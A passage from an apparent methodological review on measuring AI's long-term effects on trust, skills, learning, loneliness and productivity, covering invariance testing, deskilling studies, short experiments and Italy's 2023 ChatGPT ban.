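When only some items have shifted, researchers can let those items have different intercepts and base the comparison on the rest, an approach called *partial invariance*. Leitgöb and colleagues report a common rule that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough. Some studies have found this rule too lenient, but a more recent simulation found that partial invariance works well under various conditions.

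In the four-item example, country B scores 3.4 on two items and 3.0 on the other two. If researchers assume the lower pair is sound, they conclude that trust is equal in both countries. If they assume the higher pair is sound, they conclude that trust is 0.5 units higher in country B and that the other two items have shifted down by 0.4. Both explanations fit the answers exactly. Researchers can choose between them only with outside knowledge, such as a translator's opinion or interviews about how people understood the words.

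Checking every intercept by hand isn't practical with dozens of countries, but the *alignment method* does it automatically. It starts from the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each country, then searches for the country averages that leave the least unexplained difference between the items. It favours solutions in which a few items differ a lot and most hardly differ. In the example, it would therefore produce a trust gap of either 0 or 0.5 rather than the compromise of 0.25, but those two solutions would be equally good by its criterion. Adding a fifth item that had not shifted would make 0 the better solution.

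So the method works if most items are comparable across most countries. Its developers first suggested that up to 20% of the loadings and intercepts could differ, and later allowed more. A related method assumes that all the items may differ slightly, and pulls those differences towards zero. Leitgöb and colleagues warn that this second method can give distorted results when a few differences are large. Neither method can correct a shift shared by every item.

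### Anchoring vignettes

*Anchoring vignettes* can help with shared shifts. Everyone reads the same short description of an imaginary person and rates that person on the scale they use for themselves. For example, they might read, "Marta asks an AI assistant how much of a medicine to take, and follows its answer without checking. How much does Marta trust AI?"

Suppose people in two countries both rate their own trust at 3 out of 5 on average. They also rate the trust of Marta, a fictional person described in the survey, at 4 in the first country and 3 in the second. The first group puts itself below Marta and the second puts itself level with her, so trust is probably higher in the second country although the self-ratings are equal. If people in a country choose high numbers for everything, they will rate Marta high too, and researchers can use those ratings to correct for the habit.

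The correction assumes that people judge themselves by the same standard as they judge Marta, and that they understand the description of her in the same way in every country and year. The first assumption fails if people present themselves flatteringly to an interviewer but have no reason to flatter Marta. The second is risky in a long study, because following an AI assistant's advice on a dose without checking it may seem reckless in one wave and sensible in a later one, when assistants make fewer mistakes. Researchers could reduce this risk by stating in the vignette how often Marta's assistant is wrong.

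### What comparing changes requires

A study of change does not need every kind of invariance. If a country's intercepts and loadings stay the same from wave to wave, then

change in score = loading × change in trait.

The intercept has dropped out, so a constant error in it cancels, as any constant reporting bias would. But if someone corrects country B's translation before the second wave, the score falls by 0.2 even though nobody trusts AI less. Question drift can have the same effect.

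The loadings have to be equal in both countries for changes in their scores to be comparable. Suppose the loading is 0.8 in country A and 0.4 in country B, and trust rises by 0.5 units in each. The score rises by 0.4 points in A and 0.2 in B, so trust appears to rise half as fast in B.

Comparing changes between countries therefore requires metric invariance between the countries and scalar invariance between the waves within each country. By the usual rules, the scales for military AI and trust in scientists meet the first requirement, even though their averages are hard to compare. There is little evidence on whether AI scales meet the second, since Oksanen and colleagues tested only one scale in Finland over half a year. Research on older survey topics is somewhat encouraging. Bratt tested social and political trust over time in 31 countries and found that more than 20% of the loadings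 and intercepts differed between rounds in only two of them. But people's idea of a parliament has probably changed far less since 2002 than their idea of AI has since 2022.

### Does a comparison need these tests at all?

Scalar invariance across many countries is rare, and researchers disagree about what to do without it. Leitgöb and colleagues hold that averages can be meaningfully compared only when scales are invariant. Otherwise, a difference between countries may come from the method, and equal scores may hide a real difference. The translated trust scale shows how serious this problem is, because a reader could not tell from its average of 3.2 that the gap is false.

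Critics think the requirement has become dogma. Bratt describes an argument by Welzel and colleagues that the tests examine individuals' answers, while most comparisons are between country averages, in which individual errors cancel out. Random errors do cancel out. But if people in country B score 0.2 points too high on average, surveying more of them makes the country's average more precise without removing the error. Bratt also rejects the idea that averaging removes systematic errors.

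The critics' better argument is that a country's trust score must reflect something real, whatever its intercepts are, if it predicts what trust ought to predict, such as how many people act on AI advice. Defenders of the tests reply, with examples, that biased scores can pass this check too. Suppose people in poorer countries agree more readily with any statement and also use AI more because doctors and teachers are scarce. AI use would then be higher in countries with higher trust scores, even if trust were the same everywhere.

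Critics also point out that not every measure fits the model of a hidden trait behind every answer. Bratt gives the example of alcohol, where researchers can add up units of beer and wine without expecting people who drink more of one to drink more of the other. A count of how often Ana acted on AI advice about health, money and work is a similar measure. The total can describe her reliance even if the three counts are not correlated across people, so a poor result on an invariance test wouldn't count against the measure. Trust is different, because researchers ask several questions about it in the belief that one attitude lies behind the answers.

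Bratt also checked how much the choice of method matters, using all 11 rounds of the European Social Survey, with 546,954 respondents in 39 countries. Within each round, plain country averages had correlations of at least .98 with scores corrected by alignment. Even a single question did nearly as well. For comparisons over time within a country, the two methods also mostly gave similar results, but for political trust the correlation was only .90 in the United Kingdom and .79 in Belgium. The plain averages also made the results look more certain than they were.

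The higher agreement between countries makes sense, because countries differ so widely in trust that a small measurement error rarely changes the overall pattern. Changes within a country are usually smaller, so the same error matters more. The critics are therefore mostly right about broad comparisons of countries at one time, but a study of gradual change needs the tests more.

Researchers shouldn't discard data just because they fail a test, and the critics fairly complain that a rule requiring this would penalise researchers for surveying more than one country. But passing a test doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable, as the switch to self-completed questionnaires showed. If plain averages and corrected scores give different trends, as they did in Belgium, researchers should publish both and find out which items are responsible before reporting that trust has risen or fallen.

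## Tests of what people can do without AI

Even a scale that means the same in every country records only people's opinions of themselves, and people are poor judges of whether they have lost skills by using AI. In an experiment in Turkish high schools, students who practised maths with a chatbot did worse in a later exam but did not think they had learned less. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which cites that result, suggests that students tend to take mental effort as a sign that they are learning badly, so homework that an assistant makes easy can feel like progress. People may also see losses that haven't happened. In a survey reported by Scientific American, 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but their worry doesn't show that they had lost any.

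A study needs to test at every wave what people can do without AI, because some losses may take months to appear and others years. A low score can mean that someone has lost the skill, never learned it, or didn't try hard on the day. These causes call for different remedies, and most existing studies can't fully separate them.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. One group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the answer by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and participants answered three more questions alone. The other group worked without AI throughout.

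| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3, reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. In the second experiment they used an unaided pretest instead. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

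Some of the gap reflects reduced effort. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and lost nothing by skipping, so the skip rate mostly reflects how willing they were to try. But a gap remains among the problems people attempted. In the second experiment, those who had used AI solved 79% of these (0.71 / 0.90), and the others solved 83% (0.77 / 0.93). This difference could come from half-hearted attempts, or from the practice that the group without AI had gained by solving 11 problems alone. If practice is the cause, the AI users learned slightly less. Atrophy is not a plausible explanation, because ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to work with fractions.

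How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. These groups had similar pretest scores, but people with AI chose how to use it. The 37 who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, far more than the group without AI, although neither had used it. They must have been more able or more motivated than an easy three-question pretest could show, so the higher score of those who asked for hints may also partly reflect differences in ability or motivation.

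Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the assistant, so they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. If so, the effect might fade overnight or build up with daily use.

### Experienced doctors in Poland and Norway

To find atrophy, researchers have to study people who already had the skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors worked at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795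 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the system, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians.

But AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent looking. If busier doctors looked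 more quickly, they would have found less with or without AI.

Results from the AI-assisted examinations support this doubt. Doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked alone before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors in those trials did worse than usual when working without it. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors had less time. The difference could also be due to chance.

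Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors' skills may not have atrophied. Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. The researchers suggest that doctors become less motivated and focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping. That would mean the doctors were making less effort, which might become a habit.

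*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had an AI detection system, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

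| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no reliable change from the first phase to the last in either group. This comparison is the better test of lasting loss, but it is imprecise, and the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about 5 points. A temporary loss could also be undetectable in the average if doctors recovered during their first few examinations without AI.

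The inexperienced doctors' scores didn't change, though trainees ought to improve over the average of 17 months between their first and last phases. The trial had no group that trained for as long without AI, so it can't show whether the system held them back. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

Teenagers are still learning most of the skills that schools test. Strömberg, Lei and Wu combined up to 30 months of school records with a June 2025 survey of 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. About 80% of the students had started using generative AI, and they reported the month they started. Six months after starting, users' homework scores were 18% higher and they finished an assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower.

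To estimate these effects, the researchers used difference-in-differences. For each group that started in the same month, they compared the change in its scores with the change among students who never started. Suppose October's new users averaged 100 in September and 82 in March, while students who never used AI went from 100 to 102. The estimated effect is

(82 − 100) − (102 − 100) = −20.

This is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. The evidence for that is fairly good. The two groups' scores were nearly identical until the month users said they had started using AI, and then they separated. The result was similar in exams that used the same papers across the county, so differences in difficulty between schools' tests don't explain it. Students who reported using AI for five hours or more a week lost 30%, and those who reported using it for up to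 an hour lost 5%.

A student who loses interest in school might start using AI but would have done worse even without it. Strömberg and colleagues answer that only five students who weren't using AI had a drop of more than 20% over six months. If such drops were common, they should have been visible in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used AI. Lost interest is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although it could explain part of it.

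The effect is still surprisingly large. A 20% fall is 1.4 standard deviations of students' average scores, but the time saved on homework was only 5–6% of their weekly study time. The researchers suggest that practice matters more than the time spent on it would imply, and that students who use AI for weekend homework probably use it for other schoolwork too. Students reported afterwards when they had started using AI, although teachers had told them to check their registration dates. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

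The losses on entrance exams took longer to build up. Across all users, scores fell by about 7%. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high-school one. This evidence is weaker because students take each exam only once and the two-year estimates depend on the few students who had started using AI by mid-2023.

These results mostly look like failure to learn. Monthly exams cover recent lessons, which students who outsourced their homework may never have mastered. Entrance exams cover several years of lessons, so the loss would grow as more of those lessons came after a student started using AI. The stakes are high enough that students probably tried hard. Researchers could check for atrophy by sorting the exam questions by when students were taught the material. If someone who started using AI in 2024 also did worse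 than expected on lessons from 2022, they would have lost something they once knew.

The losses were mostly among users who finished their homework quickly. After more than five months with AI, 81% of users took less than 50 minutes, which almost no one managed without it. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results. The estimated loss after five months of use also shrank, from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers adapted. Because of this change, a study that measured the effect only in 2023 would already be out of date.

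### When people learn from AI

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a research review for Stanford University, found only 20 studies with strong causal evidence among 818 papers. None of the 20 tested students in American schools. AI usually improved students' work while they had it, but results were mixed once they had to work without it.

The Turkish maths experiment, by Bastani and colleagues, helps explain why. The researchers gave some students a general chatbot and others a version that offered hints without giving the answer. In the closed-book exam, students who had used the general chatbot did worse than classmates who had practised with a textbook (by 17%, according to Strömberg and colleagues). Those who had used the version with hints did as well as the textbook group, but no better. The students did not choose their version, so this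 is much better evidence than the fractions experiment that direct answers get in the way of learning.

Other studies found gains. In Brazil, high-school students who got AI feedback on their essays scored higher in an important writing exam. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students through a problem. More than 300 college students prepared for two exams, either with study mode or with ordinary web searches and videos. Those offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

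The company was testing its own product and was still analysing the results, but random assignment makes the microeconomics result hard to dismiss. It shows that people can learn more with an assistant than with a search engine in a session of about 40 minutes, but not how long they remember it or how many would choose study mode when they could just ask for the answer.

De Jong cites a study by Riedl and Bogert that followed chess players over time. Whether players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to engage with AI feedback. Because the players made this choice themselves, those who were better learners may also have used the feedback better. Still, chess shows how AI can help without replacing practice, since a player can choose a move and then ask the computer about it. A long study should therefore record whether people usually attempt a task before they consult an assistant,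 because two people with the same weekly hours of use could be learning very different amounts.

### Making a test that can run for years

If participants get the same questions at every wave, they may remember them or look them up afterwards. Researchers avoid this with *parallel forms*, different sets of questions meant to be equally hard. The forms are rarely exactly equal in difficulty, so a random half of the panel should take form A first and form B next, while the other half does the reverse. If form B is 4 points harder and ability hasn't changed, one half will appear to lose 4 points and the other to gain 4, and these errors will cancel out in the panel's average change.

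Over ten years, researchers will need new questions, which may be harder or easier than the old ones. They can separate changes in ability from changes in difficulty by including *linking items*, questions that appear in both the old and the new test. Suppose people average 60% in the first wave, on both the whole test and the linking items. Three years later, they average 50% on the new test but 57% on the linking items. Their ability has fallen by about 3 points, and the other 7 points come from harder new questions. This method works only if the linking items stay secret and keep their difficulty. A question about the dose of a medicine, for example, becomes useless if the recommended dose changes.

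Practice can hide a decline in ability even when the questions are new, because people learn how to take the test. The random third of the panel that answers no AI questions until the third wave, to help detect panel conditioning, could also take the ability test for the first time then. If regular participants average 60 in the first wave and 58 in the third, while the first-time test-takers average 55, then practice has added 3 points and the real decline is 5 points instead of 2, provided that similar people have dropped out of both groups.

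Statistical corrections are a poor substitute for this. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which analysts who ignored differences between birth cohorts found practice effects that did not exist. Allowing for practice very flexibly made it much harder to detect change with age. The researchers who ran the simulations recommend measuring short-term practice gains separately, which a study could do by retesting some people after two weeks, before their ability has had time to change.

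Deciding which skills to test is harder than writing the questions. The skills worth testing are those people will still need when the assistant is wrong or unavailable, such as noticing that a dose is ten times too high, following an argument in a contract, or recognising when a child's breathing is an emergency. Liu and colleagues argue that children need fractions before they can learn algebra, so even a skill that looks dispensable may be worth testing. Professionals should also be tested on specific cases. Greengrass points out that an experienced clinician may have little experience of a particular condition, so a clinician with a high overall score can still depend on AI for rare cases.

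The test should also include a comparable skill that assistants hardly help with. Jolakoski and colleagues note that reasoning about new problems usually declines earlier in life than knowledge does. If Ana's scores fall equally on tasks she gives to AI and tasks she never has, the likely cause is age or lack of effort. If they fall only on the tasks she gives to AI, AI becomes a better explanation.

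### Keeping AI out, and effort in

An unaided test is worthless if people secretly use AI. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to, which may be enough for a 13-minute experiment but not for a panel that lasts ten years. Suppose the average unaided score falls from 60 to 50, but by the second wave a fifth of the panel uses an assistant and scores 95. The measured average is then

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 95 = 59.

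A decline of 10 points appears as a decline of 1 point. This error would probably be largest in the countries where people rely on AI most.

The safest method is to test people in person, on a locked tablet or on paper. If that costs too much, researchers can supervise a random part of the sample and let the others take the test at home. The difference between the two groups' average scores gives a rough estimate of how much AI or any other help raised the scores at home. Researchers should repeat the comparison in every country and wave, since the temptation to use AI will change.

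To measure effort, researchers can record how often people skip questions and how quickly they answer, and pay a random half of those tested under supervision for correct answers. If heavy AI users score 10 points below light users without payment but only 2 points below with it, most of the gap was due to effort. Paying people for correct answers when they take the test at home would mainly reward cheating.

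### Can people get the skill back?

A relearning test shows whether a loss is reversible. After the unaided test, participants get a short lesson or some practice, and then take a parallel form. Psychologists have long known that people relearn forgotten material faster than they learned it the first time, and they call the difference savings:

savings = (time a beginner needs − time this person needs) / time a beginner needs.

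Suppose a beginner of Ana's age needs ten hours of training to judge an asthma attack from a child's breathing as well as Ana once did. If Ana needs two hours to regain that standard, her savings are 80%. Her daughter, who never learned, would need about as long as other beginners her age, so the daughter's savings would be close to zero. If Ana's score recovers after a few minutes of practice, or as soon as correct answers earn money, she probably still had most of the skill but had got out of the habit of trying.

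A relearning test can help separate all three causes of a low score and show how serious the low score is. A country whose doctors could regain their skills in a week would be in a much better position than one whose doctors had never acquired them, even if both groups had the same average score today. None of the studies above included one. The Norwegian trial comes closest, because its records could show whether doctors found fewer polyps in their first 20 examinations without AI than in later ones.

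### Catching the assistant's errors

Most people will have an assistant most of the time, so researchers also need to know whether people can tell when it is wrong. In an *error-catching test*, participants read a set of AI answers, some of them false, and say which they would accept. Researchers have to count both the false answers participants accept and the correct ones they reject, because someone who rejects every answer will catch every error.

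Suppose Ana reads 20 of an assistant's answers, five of which are wrong. In the first wave she rejects four of the wrong answers (80%) and three of the 15 right ones (20%), a difference of 60 percentage points. Three years later she rejects two of the wrong answers (40%) and none of the right ones, a difference of 40 percentage points. She now trusts the assistant more and is worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, a decline that could serve as an early warning.

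A test in which a quarter of the assistant's answers are wrong will make people more suspicious than they are in daily life. A more realistic test might contain errors in only 2% of answers. Most people who read 20 answers would see no errors, but 2,000 people would see about 800 in total. That is enough to estimate a national average, but not to score an individual. Some of the errors should stay the same from wave to wave, and others should come from current assistants, whose mistakes may be harder to spot.

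It also helps to ask participants for their own answer before they see the assistant's. This separates those who knew the answer but gave way to the assistant from those who never knew it, and the two groups need different help. Greengrass cites evidence that clinicians sometimes abandon a correct judgement after wrong advice from AI. Where assistants used to make a common mistake, researchers can check whether people now make it when working alone, which would be a sign of mis-skilling. Before participants leave, researchers must tell them about every false answer they were shown, particularly in a test about health.

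### People who learned before assistants, and after

In the earlier example, Ana's daughter scored 15 points lower at eighteen than eighteen-year-olds had ten years earlier, before assistants were common. Such a comparison can reveal a failure to learn, but not all 15 points should be attributed to AI. Fesler and colleagues note that American students' performance was already declining before AI. If the average had been falling by one point a year, that trend would account for ten of the 15 points. Researchers therefore need several years of scores from before assistants spread, and should expect some disruption from pandemic school closures.

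Today's thirty-year-olds are a poor comparison group for the daughter's generation. They learned without assistants but have used them since, so their own skills may have declined. If both groups score 55, assistants might seem to have made no difference, even though the older group had dropped from 70 and the younger group had never reached it. Old exams with surviving results offer the fairest comparison. Researchers could give a random sample of today's students the same questions under the same conditions, after checking that schools still teach the material.

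Scores from before 2022 may not exist for skills that no exam covered, such as judging whether a source is reliable. The best baseline is then from adults who learned the skill before AI assistants were available and still use them very little. Such people are unusual, and there will be fewer of them at each wave of the study, so researchers should test them first.

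## Experiments, bans and national roll-outs

Heavy users of AI differ from light users before either group has used an assistant. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, such as teaching, journalism and software development, and linked their answers to government records. Within each occupation, workers who were younger, less experienced or better paid were more likely to have used a chatbot for work. The records of these characteristics date from 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. Anyone who compared the two groups' pay in 2024 would have found that chatbot users earned more, and might have attributed the difference to chatbot use.

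A panel solves part of this problem by comparing people with their own earlier scores. But people who adopt AI might have changed differently from others even without it. For example, if people who find reading tiring adopt assistants most eagerly, their comprehension might have declined by 2030 anyway because they already read less. To measure the effect of AI itself, researchers need something that changes a person's AI use for reasons unrelated to the person, such as a coin toss, a ban, an employer's policy or a free offer.

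### Experiments that last weeks

Three large experiments have randomly assigned people to different conditions for weeks at a time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid people to give up AI. The other two experiments gave people a chatbot and varied its behaviour or the topic of conversation: Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, and Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

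| Experiment | People | What the researchers assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US users of ChatGPT | No AI assistants for 14 days, or for one day |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Text or one of two voices, and the kind of topic, for 28 days |
| Kirk and colleagues | 3,534 UK adults (2,028 for four weeks, 1,506 for one conversation) | How warm and friendly the AI was, the topic, and whether it remembered earlier conversations |

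Most of Zhao and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Among those who gave up AI for two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than among those who gave it up for a day. That is a small effect, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked an assistant. The researchers found no reliable effect on mood, general well-being or hours worked.

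Uneven dropout makes this result less certain. About 86% of the two-week group answered the final survey, but only 74% of the one-day group did, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6. So roughly one in seven of those who stayed in the two-week group would have dropped out of the one-day group. For dropout to explain the whole effect on loneliness, these people's loneliness would have to have fallen about 0.7 standard deviations more than everyone else's (0.10 / 0.135). That seems unlikely, but dropout could explain part of the effect, and with a p-value of 0.03 the result could also be due to chance.

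Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the experiment probably also left out people who could not work without it, the group that matters most to a study of dependence. Asking a random sample of people how much they would want to be paid to go two weeks without AI would be a useful measure of dependence.

In Fang and colleagues' experiment, participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but could continue for as long as they liked. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent, even after adjusting for their starting levels. Because participants chose how long to talk, this comparison was not random, even though it came from an experiment, and it is no better evidence of cause than a panel study would give.

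In the first version of the paper, people assigned to a voice also seemed slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text, after the researchers adjusted for time spent. But the more engaging voice had raised the average time from 4.4 minutes a day to 6.2, so the adjustment compares typical users of that voice with unusually keen users of text. A revised version reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole experiment, but Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they could not rule out holidays or the season as the reason.

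Kirk and colleagues altered an AI model's internal calculations to make it behave more or less as if it wanted a relationship with the user. Participants talked to it every weekday for a month. At first, they found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose in every group, and faster with the warmer versions. Over the month, 23% of participants came to like the AI less while growing more attached to it. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. A month of conversations with the warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

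Kirk and colleagues also measured reliance by asking whether people acted on the AI's advice, used its information or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. People assigned to emotional and personal topics scored 7 points higher than people assigned to political ones after one week, and 10 points higher after four weeks. The gap at one week is unsurprising, since a debate about UK policy gives people little to act on. The later increase in the gap is better evidence that reliance can build up through repeated use.

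### What a month can show about ten years

Experiments of this length can show how people first react, whether the novelty wears off and whether a change lasts for a few weeks after the experiment ends, but not where a trend will stop. Sadness at the end of Kirk and colleagues' conversations rose by 1.9 points a week. At that rate it would rise by about 100 points, the whole length of the scale, in a year. But most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. The HomeNet researchers found that some early effects of the internet disappeared or reversed within three years, and there is no reason to expect AI's early effects to last longer.

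Taking AI away from someone also doesn't show what she would be like if she had never had it. Two weeks without an assistant may be enough for Ana to start ringing her sister with health questions again, but would probably not restore her ability to judge her son's breathing if she had been losing it for five years. An experiment like Zhao and colleagues' could therefore find no improvement in a skill even if AI had badly damaged it. Testing people without AI on the first and last days would at least show which losses are quick to reverse.

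Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily minutes of use made no difference. This may mean that effects accumulate over time. But people who opened an account early differ from those who waited, and the researchers could not assign account age.

Asking 300 scattered volunteers to give up AI for a fortnight also won't produce slow changes in institutions. A town may lose its clinic if most patients consult an assistant first, and schools may stop setting essays as homework. Such changes would affect Ana's dependence more than her own habits do. Running the same experiment for years would be expensive, and few people would stick to their assigned group. Researchers who want to know about long-term effects therefore also have to study what happens when governments and employers change access to AI.

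### Comparing two changes

Strömberg and colleagues compared how exam scores changed among Chinese students who started using AI and those who did not. The same method, difference-in-differences, works for countries. For example, if country A gives everyone a free AI assistant and country B does not, researchers could test people's unaided judgement in both countries before the roll-out and two years after, then compare the changes.

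| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, free assistants | 50 | 47 | −3 |
| Country B, no offer | 52 | 51 | −1 |

The estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2 points. Comparing only the final scores would have given −4, half of which was there from the start. Looking only at country A would have given −3, which includes a decline that also happened in country B. Researchers usually get the same figure from a regression,

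score = 52 − 2A − 1T − 2(A × T),

where *A* is 1 in country A and 0 in country B, and *T* is 1 after the offer and 0 before it. The last coefficient is the effect.

The method relies on the *parallel-trends assumption* that, without the offer, scores in country A would also have fallen by 1 point. This can't be observed, but earlier test scores can help us judge whether it is plausible. If country A had fallen from 52 to 50 over the previous two years while country B stayed at 52, the gap was already growing by 2 points every two years, and the offer may have done nothing. If scores in both countries had moved together for ten years, the assumption would be more credible, but it could still be wrong, for instance if country A introduced a new school curriculum in the same year as the assistants.

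### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban ended four weeks later. Researchers used the ban to study programmers, because the code-hosting site GitHub publishes a dated record of much of their work.

A first analysis, within weeks of the ban, covered about 8,000 professional developers. It estimated that Italian output fell by around 50% for two working days, then recovered. Italians also turned to tools for bypassing internet blocks. The same researchers later replaced this analysis with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It found instead that less experienced developers became more likely to produce something on a given day, while experienced ones hardly changed. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period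 and found a loss.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | 27 March to 11 April 2023 | Eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it |
| Main measure of output | Whether a developer did any productive work that day | New projects and contributions of code |
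| Without ChatGPT | About 10% more likely to produce something, among the less experienced, for two days | 6.4% less output overall |

The findings differ most for beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been wasting beginners' time, while Bonabi and colleagues find that access to ChatGPT raised beginners' output the most. The longer study is probably the better guide to ordinary work, because a programming project takes more than two days. Easter also fell on 9 April that year, so the first working days of the ban were in a week when holidays differ between countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked for this by looking at activities ChatGPT doesn't help with, such as making a project public, and concluded that seasonal differences were unlikely to explain their result.

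A more serious weakness is that both studies have only one country with a ban. Data from thousands of developers make each country's average precise, but they can't show whether something else happened in Italy that week. If the ban had no effect and each of four countries was equally likely to have the largest unexplained change, Italy would have it one time in four. With 20 countries, it would be one time in 20, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers can get some more evidence by pretending that the ban began on other dates and checking how often they find an equally large "effect".

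Evasion makes the effect of a ban look smaller than it was. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that Italians quickly made more use of virtual private networks, which can hide a user's country from a website. Bonabi and colleagues argue, based on their own checks, that evasion and switching to other assistants hardly affected their results. Many developers also weren't using ChatGPT regularly in early 2023, which lowers the average effect. If a third of them had been, an average loss of 6.4% would mean those users lost about 19%.

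Neither study shows that Italians had lost skill by depending on ChatGPT. Imagine a programmer who completed 100 tasks a month before ChatGPT and 120 with it. If she drops to 100 during a ban, she has lost only the tool's help, but if she drops to 90, she has also lost some skill, at least until she gets back into practice. To tell these cases apart, researchers need her output from before she first used AI, and public code records often go back that far. The Italian ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, too soon for much loss of skill. A future ban or long outage would be a far more informative test, and researchers should plan the comparison in advance.

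Bonabi and colleagues also report that developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, and they treat this as a fall in skill acquisition. The figure is equally consistent with developers losing the assistant's help, because an assistant can write code for them to publish in languages they don't know.

### When employers decide

National bans are rare, but employers often make similar decisions. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 47% of workers had used chatbots for work where employers did not encourage it, and 83% where they did. This let the researchers compare similar workers in the same occupation whose use differed because of their employer's policy. Using this comparison with difference-in-differences, they found no significant effect on pay or recorded hours up to June 2024. For chatbot users as a whole, they could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

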